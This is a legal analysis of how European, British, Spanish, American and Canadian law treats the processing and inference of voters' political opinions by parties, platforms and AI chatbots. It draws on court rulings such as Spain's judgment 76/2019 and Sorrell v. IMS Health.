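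Noyb's case log, *C073-01 European Commission*, dates the complaint to November 2023 and the decision to 13 December 2024. The EDPS issued only a reprimand and considered a fine unnecessary because the Commission had stopped the practice. A noyb spokesperson told Brussels Signal that the EDPS could also have imposed a ban (*EC illegally targeted adverts at citizens using sensitive personal data, watchdog finds*, 2024). The decision is based on a separate regulation for EU institutions, whose rules are very close to the GDPR's, so it guides national authorities but does not bind them.

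### A visit to a party's website

Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded noyb, sued Facebook in 2014 over its handling of his data. In 2020 the trial court found no breach of Article 9. The court said that Schrems's recorded "interest" in various parties and politicians showed that he was interested in politics, but not what he thought.

The final judgment of the Supreme Court (Oberster Gerichtshof), announced in December 2025, reached the opposite conclusion about the data Meta had gathered elsewhere on the web. Meta's plugins, small pieces of code such as the "Like" button, were on the websites of political parties as well as on medical sites and sites for gay people. Meta's record of Schrems's activity outside Facebook included a party's website. The court treated all of Meta's collection of such data as processing of special-category data. It did not consider whether Schrems had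 visited the party's site as a supporter, an opponent or a lawyer doing research.

Meta said that it had not been looking for sensitive data and did not separate it from other data. The court accepted this but held that it was no defence. Because Meta collected all the data together and had no valid exception for at least part of it, all of the collection was unlawful. The prohibition therefore covers more data when a company does not separate sensitive data from the rest.

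The court ordered Meta to stop using data from Schrems's visits to other websites unless he specifically agreed. It also prohibited Meta from using any of his personal data for personalised advertising, political or not, because none of the legal grounds Meta claimed applied. The second order did not depend on Article 9.

The judgment binds Meta only in relation to Schrems and assesses the facts as they stood in 2020. According to heise online's *Austria's highest court prohibits Meta Platforms' business model*, it does not decide whether users give valid consent under Meta's later offer, which lets them accept personalised advertising or pay a fee. Schrems received €500 in damages because Meta failed to tell him what data it held on him. The litigation had cost more than €200,000, according to AFP's *Austria rules against Meta in marathon online privacy case* (2025).

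### Which exceptions a persuader could use

If Elena's score is special-category data, her party needs one of the exceptions in Article 9 to use it. Legitimate interests and the need to perform a contract are not among those exceptions. The party also needs a legal ground under Article 6, because Article 9 applies in addition to the general rules.

**Explicit consent** is the most straightforward route. The party's chatbot could ask Elena at the start whether it may record her views on housing and use them to tailor later messages, and she could say yes. But if she only replies that her rent has gone up, she has not consented to either. In Spain, even explicit consent would not be enough on its own.

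The Court of Justice narrowly interprets the exception for data that a person has plainly made public, though campaigns that collect social media posts would like it to be broad. Under C-252/21, the person must have intended, by a clear act, to make the data accessible to the general public. Visiting a website does not meet that test. Pressing "Like" or "Share" may meet it, but only if the person knowingly chose settings that let an unlimited number of people see the data. If the site offers no such settings, the person must have been told that anyone with access to the site could see the data, and then expressly agreed to that.

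Even a truly public statement gives a campaign only limited permission to use a person's data. In case C-446/21, the Court accepted that Schrems might have made his sexual orientation public by mentioning it at a public panel discussion. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21* (2024), this did not allow Facebook to process other data about his orientation that it had obtained elsewhere. By the same reasoning, if Elena writes in an open forum that she supports a rent freeze, a party may be able to use that post, but it may not treat the post as permission to infer the rest of her politics from her magazines. The Court also ruled that a platform may not pool all its data on a person for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data, as summarised in SCL's *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max Schrems*. This limit also applies to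 ordinary personal data.

The exception for a party's members and regular contacts does not cover Elena, who has never dealt with this party. A single exchange with its chatbot would hardly count as "regular contact". Even with members, a party that gave its membership list to a platform for the platform's own purposes would break the rule against passing the data on without consent.

A party that relies on substantial public interest needs a statute. The GDPR's preamble mentions parties that compile political opinions, but Ferrer Martín de Vidales points out that a preamble only explains the binding articles and does not authorise anything. The statute must also be specific. The Austrian company relied on a provision for address traders in Austria's trade code, but the Federal Administrative Court held that it did not justify the party scores.

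The exception for legal claims let the Austrian company keep some of its scores while it was in court over them, but it does not cover using them to persuade people.

Unless its national parliament has passed a law such as Ireland's, a party in most of the EU must get a stranger's consent before profiling her politics, and few strangers are likely to give it.

### The British exception for parties

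The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's text when it left the EU, and has used the public-interest exception to give political parties a general permission. Under paragraph 22 of Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018, a registered political party does not need consent to process data revealing political opinions where this is necessary for its political activities. These include campaigning, fundraising, political surveys and casework for constituents.

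The permission does not apply if the processing is likely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress. A person can require the party in writing to stop using their data this way, and the party must keep a document explaining how it complies. The permission covers only political opinions, so a party that guesses voters' religion from their surnames needs another justification. It also does not cover campaign groups that are not registered as parties.

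If Elena lived in Leeds, her party could lawfully give her a score for rent freezes and pass it to a chatbot, provided it met the other rules, including telling her how it uses her data. She could object in writing, but only if she knew about the score. An Austrian court would probably prohibit this practice, which is normal campaigning in Britain. Article 9 is nearly the same in both countries, but their national laws under its public-interest exception differ.

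### If almost any text reveals politics

Taken literally, the Court of Justice's test covers a very large amount of data. It treats information as special-category data whenever someone could infer a political opinion from it, even if the inference is wrong or nobody intends to make it. A newspaper subscription would qualify, and perhaps a postcode combined with an age. Ordinary email would too, because a capable language model can make some guess about the writer's politics from a single page. An email provider cannot rely on its contract with the user to process special-category data, so it would need explicit consent to store the messages. Truth on the Market's *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case* (2023) criticized the Court for giving little guidance on when browsing data become sensitive.

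The objection is serious. When everybody breaks a prohibition, authorities have wide discretion over whom to pursue, and companies have little reason to take care because doing so will not make them compliant.

The decided cases are less sweeping than the test. All of them involved something more than a theoretical possibility of inference:

- In Lithuania, any reader could make the deduction at once from a published name.
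- Austrian Post had made the inference itself, recorded it and sold it.
- The European Commission chose its keywords in order to sort people by their views.
- Meta had recorded a visit to a political party's own website.

None of these rulings classifies a bare postcode or an unremarkable email as political data. They could be read as requiring that the controller has drawn the political inference, is using the data because of what they suggest about politics, or holds data whose political meaning is obvious. That reading would be sensible and would exclude the email provider from the prohibition, but it is hard to reconcile with the Court's statement that the controller's purpose does not matter. Purpose can help to bring data within the prohibition, as it did with "brexit", but on the Court's wording an innocent purpose does not keep them out.

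The uncertainty makes little difference to the tools that campaigns have used for years. A database with a column for likely party support falls within Article 9 on any of these readings, and so does an audience picked by political proxies.

Language models make protection harder to establish because they can act on a likely political opinion that nobody has recorded. Suppose Elena's party deletes the score and tells its chatbot only that she is 46, rents her home, reads these two magazines and belongs to a tenants' association. The model may still talk to her as it would to someone on the left, because people like her in its training data usually were. Under the Court's broad test, these facts together probably reveal enough to be covered, and the party is plainly supplying them for a political reason. But with no recorded guess as evidence, an authority would have to show what the facts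 revealed or how the party was using them. The problem is greater with a general-purpose assistant that infers a user's ideology during a conversation.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would change several digital laws at once (Austrian Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). An earlier draft, which leaked that month, would have settled the question of inference in the companies' favour by limiting Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact. Article 9 might then not have covered Austrian Post's scores or the Commission's own keywords. The Commission left that change out of the published proposal.

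The published text would add an exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI systems. This partly answers the objection about ordinary text, since a developer that trains a model on large amounts of writing will inevitably take in some political opinions. The exception would allow this if the developer took measures to avoid collecting special-category data and removed any it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to keep the data from shaping the system's outputs or reaching others. A party that deliberately feeds political profiles to a chatbot could hardly meet those conditions, since it wants the data to shape the output.

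The narrower definition of personal data could have mattered more to campaigns. Under the proposal, information would not count as personal data for an organisation that had no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another organisation could. This would have made no difference to a party that holds Elena's name and phone number. But an advertiser that, like the Commission on X, picks keywords and never learns who sees the message might have argued that it was not handling personal data. The platform would still have been responsible, since it can identify its users.

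The member states' governments have rejected that definition, so it may be dropped in the negotiations. Until a final text takes effect, Article 9, as the courts have interpreted it, still covers data that reveal a political opinion indirectly.

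## The Spanish Constitutional Court's ruling on party databases of political opinion

A party can rely on the public-interest exception in Article 9 of the GDPR only if a national statute provides for it. Spain passed such a statute in December 2018. In judgment 76/2019 of 22 May 2019, the Spanish Constitutional Court unanimously annulled its central provision because Parliament had not specified the purpose of the files on voters, the limits on them or the safeguards for the people in them. The Court did not hold that parties may never keep such files. It also did not address the Ombudsman's argument that AI can divert voters' will without their knowledge.

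### How the provision became law

The Socialist group in Congress proposed the provision in April 2018 as amendment 331 to a data-protection bill. Its stated purpose was partly to prevent another case like Cambridge Analytica. According to the Tribunal Constitucional, the amendment also restricted campaigns that advertised on social media using systematic and exhaustive profiles of voters. Such a campaign would have had to assess the risks beforehand and stop if it could not reduce a high risk. It would also have had to tell recipients who was responsible for the advertising and how it had selected them. Parliament dropped those restrictions but kept the permission to collect political opinions.

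The result was Article 58 bis of the electoral law, which had five paragraphs:

1. Parties' collection of data on people's political opinions "in the framework of their electoral activities" would be in the public interest only if there were "adequate safeguards".
2. Parties, coalitions and groups of electors may use personal data from websites and other publicly accessible sources for political activities during the election period.
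3. Electronic election messages and paid election advertising on social networks do not count as commercial communications.
4. Senders must prominently identify these messages as electoral.
5. Recipients must have a simple and free way to object.

The Ombudsman challenged only paragraph 1, and the challenge reached the Court 54 days before the general election. It arrived on 5 March 2019, the day the official gazette published the decree dissolving Parliament, as noted in PDLI's *El Defensor del Pueblo recurre ante el Tribunal Constitucional la norma* (2019).

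### The data agency's attempt to repair it

Two days after the challenge, Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, tried to supply the missing safeguards. Its *Circular 1/2019, de 7 de marzo* (2019) let parties collect only opinions that people had freely expressed, and only from sources that anyone could consult, which excluded posts visible only to a person's friends. Parties could not process any other personal data from which AI or large-scale data analysis might infer someone's ideology. The circular also banned microtargeting and allowed profiles only of broad groups, not individuals.

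If Elena had lived in Spain, a party could legally have recorded her public post in favour of a rent freeze during the election period, but it would have had to delete the record after the election. It would not have been allowed to infer the same opinion from her magazines.

The circular also required a party to assess the risks and then, at least 14 weeks before the election period began, either consult the agency or send it the assessment with an explanation of how the party would reduce those risks. This deadline is hard to meet before an early election, because nobody outside the government might know the date that far ahead. For the elections of 28 April and 26 May 2019, the agency shortened the deadline to three weeks before the campaign.

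### The government's defence

The government's lawyer argued that the law improved voters' protection. He read paragraph 1 narrowly, as allowing collection only during elections and only by the parties standing in them, and said its aim was to make democracy work better.

He argued that the safeguards could be found in the wording of the paragraph itself, the reasons given for amendment 331, and the general rules in the GDPR and the Spanish data-protection statute. He said the agency's circular had only spelled out what those general rules already required. If he was right, the Ombudsman's other complaints would largely fail too, because they were all based on the claim that the safeguards were missing.

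### The three defects

The Spanish Constitution protects personal data as a fundamental right. The Court describes this right as a person's power to decide who may hold their data and for what purpose. Parliament can restrict the right only through a statute that sets out the conditions precisely enough for people to foresee how it will affect them.

**The statute assumed a public interest without identifying it.** The government suggested the better functioning of democracy, but Spanish democracy already works through parties, so almost anything useful to a party would meet that description. The Court thought the reasoning might be circular. In a judgment from 2000, it had refused to let public authorities restrict the same right by invoking an undefined "public interest". Here, the Court said, Parliament had in effect left the parties to set the limits on their own powers.

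**The statute did not limit what parties could do with the data.** Its only condition, in paragraph 1, was that parties collect the data as part of "electoral activities". The government read this as the election period, but the Court pointed out that only paragraph 2 used that narrower term. Parties can carry out electoral activities at any time, and elections are frequent anyway. A voter could not tell from the statute whether a party might buy her data from a broker, combine them with her social media posts, or keep the result for ten years.

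The statute required "adequate" safeguards but did not specify any. The Court held that Parliament must put safeguards in the law that authorises the processing, or refer expressly and precisely to other rules of sufficient legal rank. How strong the safeguards must be depends on the kind of processing, the sensitivity of the data, and the likelihood and seriousness of abuse. Anonymous statistics need less protection than records about individuals. Parliament must also revise the safeguards when necessary and check whether new technology offers a less intrusive way to do the same thing.

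The Court treated these as three independent violations. A new law would have to avoid all of them.

### Why the circular could not save the law

The circular the government relied on supported the Ombudsman's main point. In its preamble, the AEPD explained that it had to identify the safeguards because the legislature had not established them.

The Court's more basic objection was that the AEPD may issue circulars explaining how it will apply data-protection law, but cannot make choices that the Constitution reserves to Parliament. If it could, Parliament might authorise any intrusion and leave the agency to decide how to protect voters. The agency could also change those protections later without a vote in Parliament.

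The general law could not fill the gap either. The GDPR has 99 articles and the Spanish statute has 97, plus many additional provisions, but neither has specific safeguards for data on political opinions, so somebody would have had to choose which of the general rules applied. The GDPR's public-interest exception also requires national legislatures to provide "suitable and specific measures", and a national law that only refers back to the GDPR does not meet that requirement. The reasons given for amendment 331 could help a court interpret the law but could not add rules that Parliament had left out.

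Spanish courts normally try to save a statute by choosing a reading that is compatible with the Constitution. Commentators disagreed over whether that would work here. Arenas Ramiro (2019) reports that Ricard Martínez thought reading paragraph 1 together with the GDPR's duties could let parties run modern campaigns while giving citizens the means to object. Borja Adsuara replied that interpretation could not correct what the words plainly said. The Court reached the same conclusion as Adsuara, because the statute had a gap and there were no competing readings to choose between.

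Without paragraph 1, the general prohibition applied again. At least on paper, it protects voters more than the circular did, even though the circular's rules were strict.

### Why the Court needed no proof of misuse

The Ombudsman did not have to show that any party had manipulated anyone. The Court said it did not need to suspect an unconstitutional purpose or expect the data to harm people. A court judges whether a restriction is proportionate by asking whether it serves a legitimate aim, whether a milder measure would do, and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion. It cannot apply this test unless the statute states the aim. The lack of safeguards was also an interference with the right in itself, as serious as a direct intrusion into its core.

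The result therefore does not depend on how well political profiles persuade. The Ombudsman's challenge to paragraph 1 would have succeeded whether experiments showed that they add half a percentage point or ten. Evidence of their effect would matter more under a properly drafted law, because a court could then ask whether the files served their stated aim.

### When consent is not enough

Under Article 9.1 of Spain's data-protection statute, consent alone cannot justify processing data mainly to identify someone's ideology, trade-union membership, religion, sexual orientation, beliefs, or racial or ethnic origin. The GDPR allows member states to restrict consent in this way, and the other exceptions in its Article 9 remain available.

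The earlier Spanish statute allowed organizations to process data on people's ideology with their express consent. In 2015 the AEPD fined the Assemblea Nacional Catalana, a Catalan pro-independence association, €200,000 for processing such data without that consent, according to Spain's official gazette (BOE, 2022). The case later reached the Constitutional Court. Under the current rule, even an association that obtained consent would need another exception if the main purpose of the processing was to identify people's ideology.

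The words "main purpose" are open to interpretation. A program that scores Elena's likely vote has hardly any other purpose, so her consent would not make the score lawful. But a party's chatbot might ask if it may remember her views on rent so that it can answer her questions better. The party could argue that the main purpose was to hold a useful conversation, and the statute does not make clear whether that is enough. The judgment seems stricter, since the Court wrote that Parliament had fully excluded consent as a basis. However, the Court was summarising the rule in that passage and had no dispute about consent before it.

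A drawback of the rule is that someone willing to let a party record her opinions cannot authorise it by consent alone. But this also means others have little to gain by pressuring her to consent, which matters most when the request comes from an employer or a local official.

### What the ruling left in place

Paragraphs 2 to 5 remained in force because nobody had asked the Court to review them. The Court applied only the Spanish Constitution and left any conflict between Spanish law and the GDPR to the ordinary courts. It also noted that the GDPR does not rule out national laws that let parties collect political opinions, provided those laws contain adequate safeguards.

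Paragraph 2 causes the most difficulty because it lets parties use "personal data" from public websites during the election period but does not specify whether this includes political opinions. The Ombudsman assumed that it did. Arenas Ramiro likewise concludes that parties can no longer "collect" opinions but that the surviving paragraphs still permit uses of them during the election period, although a party can hardly use an opinion from a website without first collecting it.

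A narrower reading fits the judgment better: paragraph 2 would cover ordinary personal data, such as a published email address, while political opinions would stay under the general prohibition. Otherwise, paragraph 2 would authorise much of what the Court struck down in paragraph 1. Paragraph 2 limits when parties can use data and where the data can come from, which paragraph 1 did not, but it describes the purpose only as "political activities", and its main protection is the right to object. A party could still try to rely on the GDPR's exception for opinions that a person has plainly made public.

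Arenas Ramiro notes that the central electoral board, which supervises Spanish elections, defines the election period as running from the official call to polling day. Parties can therefore rely on paragraph 2 for some weeks, and for longer in a year with several elections.

Paragraph 3 matters more for chatbots. The Spanish anti-spam rule requiring prior consent does not apply to election messages because they are not commercial communications. Under the circular, the party must still have obtained the phone number lawfully, say who is writing and that the message is electoral, and stop if the recipient objects. In 2025, the AEPD still listed the circular under *Administrative resolutions* on its site, although the paragraph that prompted most of it was no longer in force.

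### Criticism from scholars

The ruling seems to have surprised few commentators. The case note *Sentencia del Tribunal Constitucional n.º 76/2019, de 22 de mayo* is subtitled "chronicle of a death foretold". The more useful criticism concerns what the judgment did not fix.

García Sanz (2019), in *Tratamiento de datos personales de las opiniones políticas en el marco electoral*, partly blames the GDPR. It gives parties several public-interest grounds for processing sensitive data, and its vague terms could give legal cover to practices that show little respect for voters. The court's annulment of one paragraph of Spanish law left these GDPR provisions unchanged.

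Arenas Ramiro expects parties to keep processing voters' data whatever the Court rules, and therefore wants Parliament to write safeguards into law, using the circular as a starting point. Arenas Ramiro would also treat digital election messages as commercial, so that parties needed consent to send them. This would restrict chatbots whether or not they had a profile of the voter, while limits on political data cannot restrict a chatbot that has no profile. It would also make it harder for new parties to reach voters.

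The present system relies on people objecting, and few do. Voters could ask to have their address left out of the copies of the electoral roll that parties receive, but applying online required a digital certificate, a form of electronic identification that many people lacked. A private group set up its own opt-out list in April 2019, and just over 5,000 people joined in the first week. The party Ciudadanos had opposed such lists when the AEPD consulted on its circular.

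### The Socialist Party's targeting tool

The AEPD had a chance to apply these rules in July 2023. Six days before a general election, the newspaper El Confidencial reported that the Socialist Party was using software called TESELA to find potential voters. The agency ordered an investigation the next day and inspected the supplier, Tyrceo, the day after that.

According to the AEPD's *Resolución de archivo de actuaciones*, the tool combined past election results for each census section or postcode with residents' age bands, income, education and housing tenure. It also had topics of interest and lifestyle labels such as "gamers" and "bikers". Spain has about 37,000 census sections, according to the press report that the agency summarised. With some 37 million voters, that is roughly a thousand voters per section.

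The agency found no evidence that the party could obtain data about identifiable people through TESELA. It concluded that nobody had processed personal data, because the information was aggregated, and that it should close the case.

This seems right for the maps and statistics. Knowing that many tenants live in Elena's section is different from recording that Elena probably wants a rent freeze, and the Austrian courts made roughly this distinction in the Austrian Post case. But the party also bought advertising. One order was for a video aimed at people aged 18 to 35 in selected sections, and the agency does not explain in its published reasoning how these people were identified. The party's advertising contract stated that Tyrceo would be responsible for any personal data used and had collected them with consent. Another contract, between Tyrceo and the consultancy Sanmartín, specified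 that the profiles would reveal no political ideology. The delivery of the advertising may well have been lawful, but the agency should have analysed it separately. In its reasoning, the agency mentions neither Article 58 bis nor the 2019 judgment, and the only data-protection principle it tests is security and confidentiality.

The case shows that a campaign can do a lot of targeting without keeping a file on anyone. A language model could write a different message for each of the 37,000 sections using only public statistics.

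### A law that let parties infer opinions with AI

Suppose that the Spanish Parliament now passed a law reading: "Parties may use artificial intelligence to estimate voters' political opinions in the public interest, with adequate safeguards." It would fail for the same reasons as paragraph 1. A better draft would have to answer several questions in the statute itself:

- **What is the aim?** "Better communication with voters" is about as vague as better democratic functioning. "Informing people who rarely vote about how to do so" is specific, but it is hard to see why a party would need their opinions for that.
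- **Which data and which uses?** The law would have to say whether a party may draw inferences from purchases, photographs or private messages, and whether it may pass the resulting score to the company that runs its chatbot.
- **Why individuals?** A court would ask whether a less intrusive method could achieve the same aim. After the TESELA case, an opponent could point to statistics on small areas.
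- **What protects people from mistakes?** Software that infers opinions will get many people wrong. Voters would need to learn of their score and have a way to correct or delete it, and the party would have to erase it after the election.

Evidence on how much profiles add to a message's persuasiveness would be awkward for the law's defenders whether the effect was small or large. A small effect would mean that the files do little for any aim that depends on persuading people, while a large one would strengthen the Ombudsman's argument about free voting.

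The Court described freedom of ideology as including the freedom to keep silent about one's politics. In 2019 the government could reply that nobody had to declare an opinion and that the law concerned opinions people had already expressed. That defence would be much weaker for a system built to infer opinions people have chosen not to express. Even a carefully drafted law allowing such inference might therefore fail on this ground, though the Court did not have to decide this and has not said so.

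A party that did not infer people's political opinions would not need such a law. If it had obtained Elena's number lawfully, its chatbot could send her a text under paragraph 3 that was identified as electoral and argued for a rent freeze. The prohibition on political data would become relevant once the chatbot began to record her political opinions.

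## Constitutional limits in the United States, Canada and Romania

The Spanish Constitutional Court annulled a statute because it protected voters' political data too weakly. Constitutions can also limit how far a legislature may protect such data. In the United States, the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech imposes this limit. Canada's federal parties have relied instead on the division of powers between Parliament and the provinces. Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled an election in response to online manipulation, but did not rule on voters' data.

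### How a limit on data became a limit on speech

The leading U.S. case, the Supreme Court's *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc* (2011), is about selling medicines. Drug companies send salespeople, known as detailers, to persuade doctors to prescribe their brands. Pharmacies sell records of what each doctor prescribes to data firms, which lease reports on individual doctors to the drug companies. Detailers use these reports to decide which doctors to visit and how to pitch the drug to each of them, much as a political party uses a score like Elena's.

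In 2007, Vermont passed a law against this. Unless the doctor consented, pharmacies could not sell the records or let anyone use them for marketing, and drug companies could not use them for marketing either. The Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three, in four steps:

1. **The law singled out one kind of speech and one kind of speaker.** Researchers, insurers, journalists and the state itself could use the records, but drug companies could not use them to market drugs. Vermont's legislature had also written that the companies' marketing goals were often "in conflict with the goals of the state", so the Court concluded that the law was aimed at a viewpoint.
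2. **Making speech less effective can violate the First Amendment just as banning it can.** Detailers could still visit doctors and say what they liked. Vermont had only taken away data that helped them say it well. The Court compared this to a law forbidding trade magazines to buy ink.
3. **Such a law must therefore pass heightened scrutiny.** The state has to show at least that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and that the legislature designed it to do so.
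4. **Vermont's reasons failed that test.** The law did little for doctors' privacy when almost anyone except a marketer could see the records. Doctors who felt harassed could refuse visits. As for the worry that detailers influenced prescriptions, the Court replied that "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it".

In Sorrell v. IMS Health, the U.S. Supreme Court said there was a strong argument that data are speech, but it did not decide the question, although people sometimes cite the case as if it had. The Court did not need to decide, because Vermont's law would have been unconstitutional even if the records were an ordinary commodity.

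Justice Breyer, writing for the three dissenters, saw the law as ordinary business regulation. He reasoned that Vermont had only deprived companies of data that could help them write better sales messages, and that pharmacies had collected those data because the government required it. He thought courts should review such a law much more leniently.

### What this means for a ban on political profiling

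If a state barred campaigns from estimating voters' opinions from personal data or from using those estimates to tailor messages, retailers, pollsters and academics could still make the same estimates. The law would single out a kind of speech (political persuasion) and a kind of speaker (campaigns), as Vermont's law did.

It would also be harder to defend than Vermont's, because American courts protect political speech more strongly than advertising. A law that burdens political speech because of its content usually faces strict scrutiny, which means the state must prove a compelling interest and use the narrowest effective means. Breyer's dissent would not help the state much, since it relied on the view that drug marketing deserves less protection than what he called "core" political speech.

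Vermont showed that the data made detailing more effective, but the Court counted this against the law because the state was trying to weaken effective speech. A state that defended a profiling ban with experiments showing that profiles make chatbots much more persuasive might face the same objection. In Spain, similar evidence could help to justify a restriction. An American state would do better to argue from privacy, discrimination or deception. The Court noted that Vermont had never claimed that detailing was false or misleading.

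Allowing profiling with consent would not necessarily make the ban constitutional. The Court accepted that people's own choices can protect a privacy measure from challenge, citing an earlier case that upheld a law letting householders stop unwanted mail. But it called the choice in Vermont's law contrived, because a doctor could only let everyone use the records or let everyone except the disfavoured marketers use them. The Court also suggested that a rule might burden less speech if it applied only to people who had opted in to it. A right to object is therefore more likely to survive a challenge than the European default, under which a party may not profile a voter who has said nothing.

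### The case for a general privacy law

The best answer to this objection is in the majority opinion. The Court wrote that Vermont could have protected doctors through "a more coherent policy", allowing the sale or disclosure of the records only in a few well-justified circumstances. It gave the federal health-privacy statute, HIPAA, as an example and said that a law of that type would present "quite a different case". On this view, Vermont lost because it let nearly everybody use the records except speakers it disliked. A statute that kept data on people's political opinions from everyone, with few exceptions, would not favor any side in a debate.

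This seems right as a reading of *Sorrell*, but it may give supporters less than they want, since the Court said only that the state "might have a stronger position". A rule covering all use of political opinions would also apply to pollsters, journalists and political scientists, who have free-speech claims of their own. Exceptions also tend to accumulate. For instance, copying the GDPR's Article 9 would include its exception for parties' members and regular contacts, which a new campaign group could challenge as favouring established speakers.

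Litigation over New Jersey's Daniel's Law suggests that even privacy laws without a marketing rule can be vulnerable to constitutional challenge. The law lets judges and certain other officials stop others from disclosing their home addresses. The state's supreme court held that people seeking damages under it need not prove anything about the discloser's state of mind. First Amendment experts quoted in Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* thought this ruling had probably doomed the law, because the federal appeals court hearing the constitutional challenge had hinted that liability without fault could make it unconstitutional. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*, the appeals court let the cases against data brokers continue while it considered the challenge. A general political-privacy law would have to avoid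 imposing liability without fault, as well as the problem with Vermont's law, which was whom it targeted.

### What the states exempt, and New Jersey's exception

American legislatures have rarely tested these limits, because their privacy laws mostly do not restrict political profiling. *'It Would Cost Us Millions'* (Greenwood, 2026) counts more than 20 states with comprehensive privacy laws. California's applies to for-profit businesses, not to parties or candidates' committees. Virginia's exempts nonprofit organisations, a term the legislature extended to political organisations in 2022. Neither law lists political opinion as sensitive data. State privacy laws also commonly exclude information from public government records, and most campaign files start with voter rolls.

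The companies that supply those files are more exposed to regulation. On 30 June 2026, New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, signed a law, introduced two days earlier, that bans the sale of sensitive data and requires data brokers to register with the state. EPIC's *New Jersey Bans the Sale of Sensitive Data, Creates Data Broker Registry* (2026) notes that the ban applies regardless of how many people's data an organisation holds, and that only Maryland has a ban as complete. According to Brandmeyer's *Data Brokers & Beyond*, the registry also covers businesses that collect data directly from consumers and sell it to brokers.

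*Confusion persists over enforcement of N.J. data privacy law* (Wildstein, 2026) lists the law's sensitive categories, which include race or ethnicity, religious beliefs, health, sexual orientation, immigration status and precise location, but not political opinion. Campaigns are worried about the law because vendors use several of these categories to predict how people will vote. If Elena lived in Newark, a broker could apparently still sell a party the estimate that she favours a rent freeze, but not her likely religion. The law restricts some of the data used to build a political profile but does not protect the political opinion inferred from it, which is nearly the reverse of what Article 9 did for Austrian Post's scores.

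The penalties caused the alarm, because a broker can be fined up to $50,000 for each record. New Jersey has about 6.7 million registered voters, so unlawfully selling the records of 1 per cent of them could in theory lead to a fine of $3.35 billion. Annual registration fees range from $5,000 to $1.5 million, compared with $6,000 in California. Data Trust, the main supplier of voter data to Republican campaigns, told Greenwood in September 2026 that it might have to drop the state from its files. A competitor, L2, said it could afford the fee but objected on principle. NGP VAN, which runs the Democratic Party's voter database, had also warned in July that it might stop serving New Jersey.

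Both parties' suppliers want the New Jersey law changed, and the trade association for political consultants is asking legislators to repeal and replace it. An unnamed official in the governor's administration said in July that the state would not seek penalties while the legislature fixed the problems. The attorney general's office then said only that it would judge each case on its facts. The state also postponed registration until April 2027. It is still unclear whether volunteers or paid canvassers who collect voters' details count as data collectors, according to the New Jersey Globe's *N.J. campaigns brace for voter data shutdown under new law*.

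By September, political data firms were mostly lobbying rather than suing, though AdExchanger's *Do Not Fuhgeddabout New Jersey's Data Broker Law Because It's Already Live* reported that industry and political groups were floating constitutional challenges. The ban on sales looks fairly strong under *Sorrell*, since it applies to every seller and does not depend on what the buyer intends to say. An exemption for campaigns, which several campaign insiders want, could weaken it, because a shoe company could then argue that the state lets some speakers buy the data and not others. The state could reply that it exempted campaigns because the Constitution gives political speech the most protection. It is hard to predict which argument would win.

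### Rulings on AI-made election content

States have legislated more readily against deceptive AI content than against profiling, but the First Amendment has limited those laws too. In 2024, California prohibited people from knowingly spreading materially deceptive, digitally altered content about candidates in the months around an election. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris advertisement using an imitation of her voice, challenged the law in *Kohls v. Bonta*. Judge John Mendez blocked most of it that October, partly because it required a label on satire so large that it would fill the screen in a video like Kohls's. In August 2025 he ruled that the law violated the First Amendment. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to block or label such content, because it conflicted with the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for their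 users' posts.

Kohls also challenged a Minnesota law that makes some election deepfakes a crime. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. She found that it did not cover his labelled parodies, and that the legislator suing alongside him had waited too long to ask for urgent relief. She did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

Unlike Vermont, California had an interest in stopping deception rather than persuasion itself. Its law still failed because it restricted too much protected speech. A state would find it even harder to restrict a chatbot based on what it tells voters if the chatbot argues from true facts.

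### Canada: who may protect voters from the parties

Canada's two main federal privacy statutes do not apply to federal political parties. In August 2019, three residents of British Columbia used the province's privacy law to ask the parties what data they held about the three, how they used it and who else had it. The parties described what they held and referred the residents to their privacy policies. Dissatisfied, the residents complained to the provincial privacy commissioner. They worried that parties were scoring people as supporters or opponents without consent, and microtargeting or avoiding them based on the scores.

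The Liberals, Conservatives and New Democrats replied that a province could not regulate them. None of the rulings turned on free speech. They turned on two doctrines of Canadian federalism, which McCarthy Tétrault's *BC Privacy Regulator Finds BC Privacy Law Applies to Federal Political Parties* sets out in its account of the commissioner's 2022 decision:

- Under *paramountcy*, federal law prevails where it conflicts with provincial law. The decision found no conflict, because a party could obey both the provincial privacy law and the Canada Elections Act.
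- Under *interjurisdictional immunity*, a provincial law does not apply where it seriously intrudes on the core of a federal power. The decision found that privacy duties did not stop the parties from doing their work.

The parties asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to quash the decision and lost. In *Liberal Party of Canada v. The Complainants* (2024), the judge began by tying control over personal information to autonomy and dignity, which he placed at the heart of democracy. He warned that harvesting data to profile and microtarget voters could erode trust in the political system. According to MLT Aikins' *B.C. Court decision*, he also stressed that the provincial law left intact the parties' power under federal law to collect and use data. The parties appealed in June 2024.

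Parliament then exempted federal parties from provincial privacy laws, with effect from 31 May 2000, through Part 4 of Bill C-4, a bill mostly about the cost of living. According to the Standing Senate Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs' *Privacy Issues Regarding Federal Political Parties under the Canada Elections Act* (2026), lawyers for the parties argued that volunteers could not comply with as many as 14 overlapping laws, that voters should have the same rights everywhere, and that regulating how parties communicate with voters amounts to regulating federal elections. These are reasonable arguments for one national law, but they are weaker as a defence of Part 4, which lets each party write its own privacy policy. Caroline Simard, who enforces the Canada Elections Act, told senators that her office would need expertise in 15 policies.

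The Senate voted to let the exemption expire after three years, to give the government time to write stronger rules. The House of Commons rejected the time limit on 12 March 2026, and the bill became law the same day. Two weeks later the government introduced Bill C-25, which received royal assent on 18 June (Government of Canada, 2026). Geist (2026), in *Still Not a Privacy Law*, says C-25 as introduced added security safeguards, notice to people affected by serious data breaches, and a ban on selling personal information. It did not require consent or give people a right to see or correct the information a party holds on them. The new duties would bind a party only through its own privacy policy.

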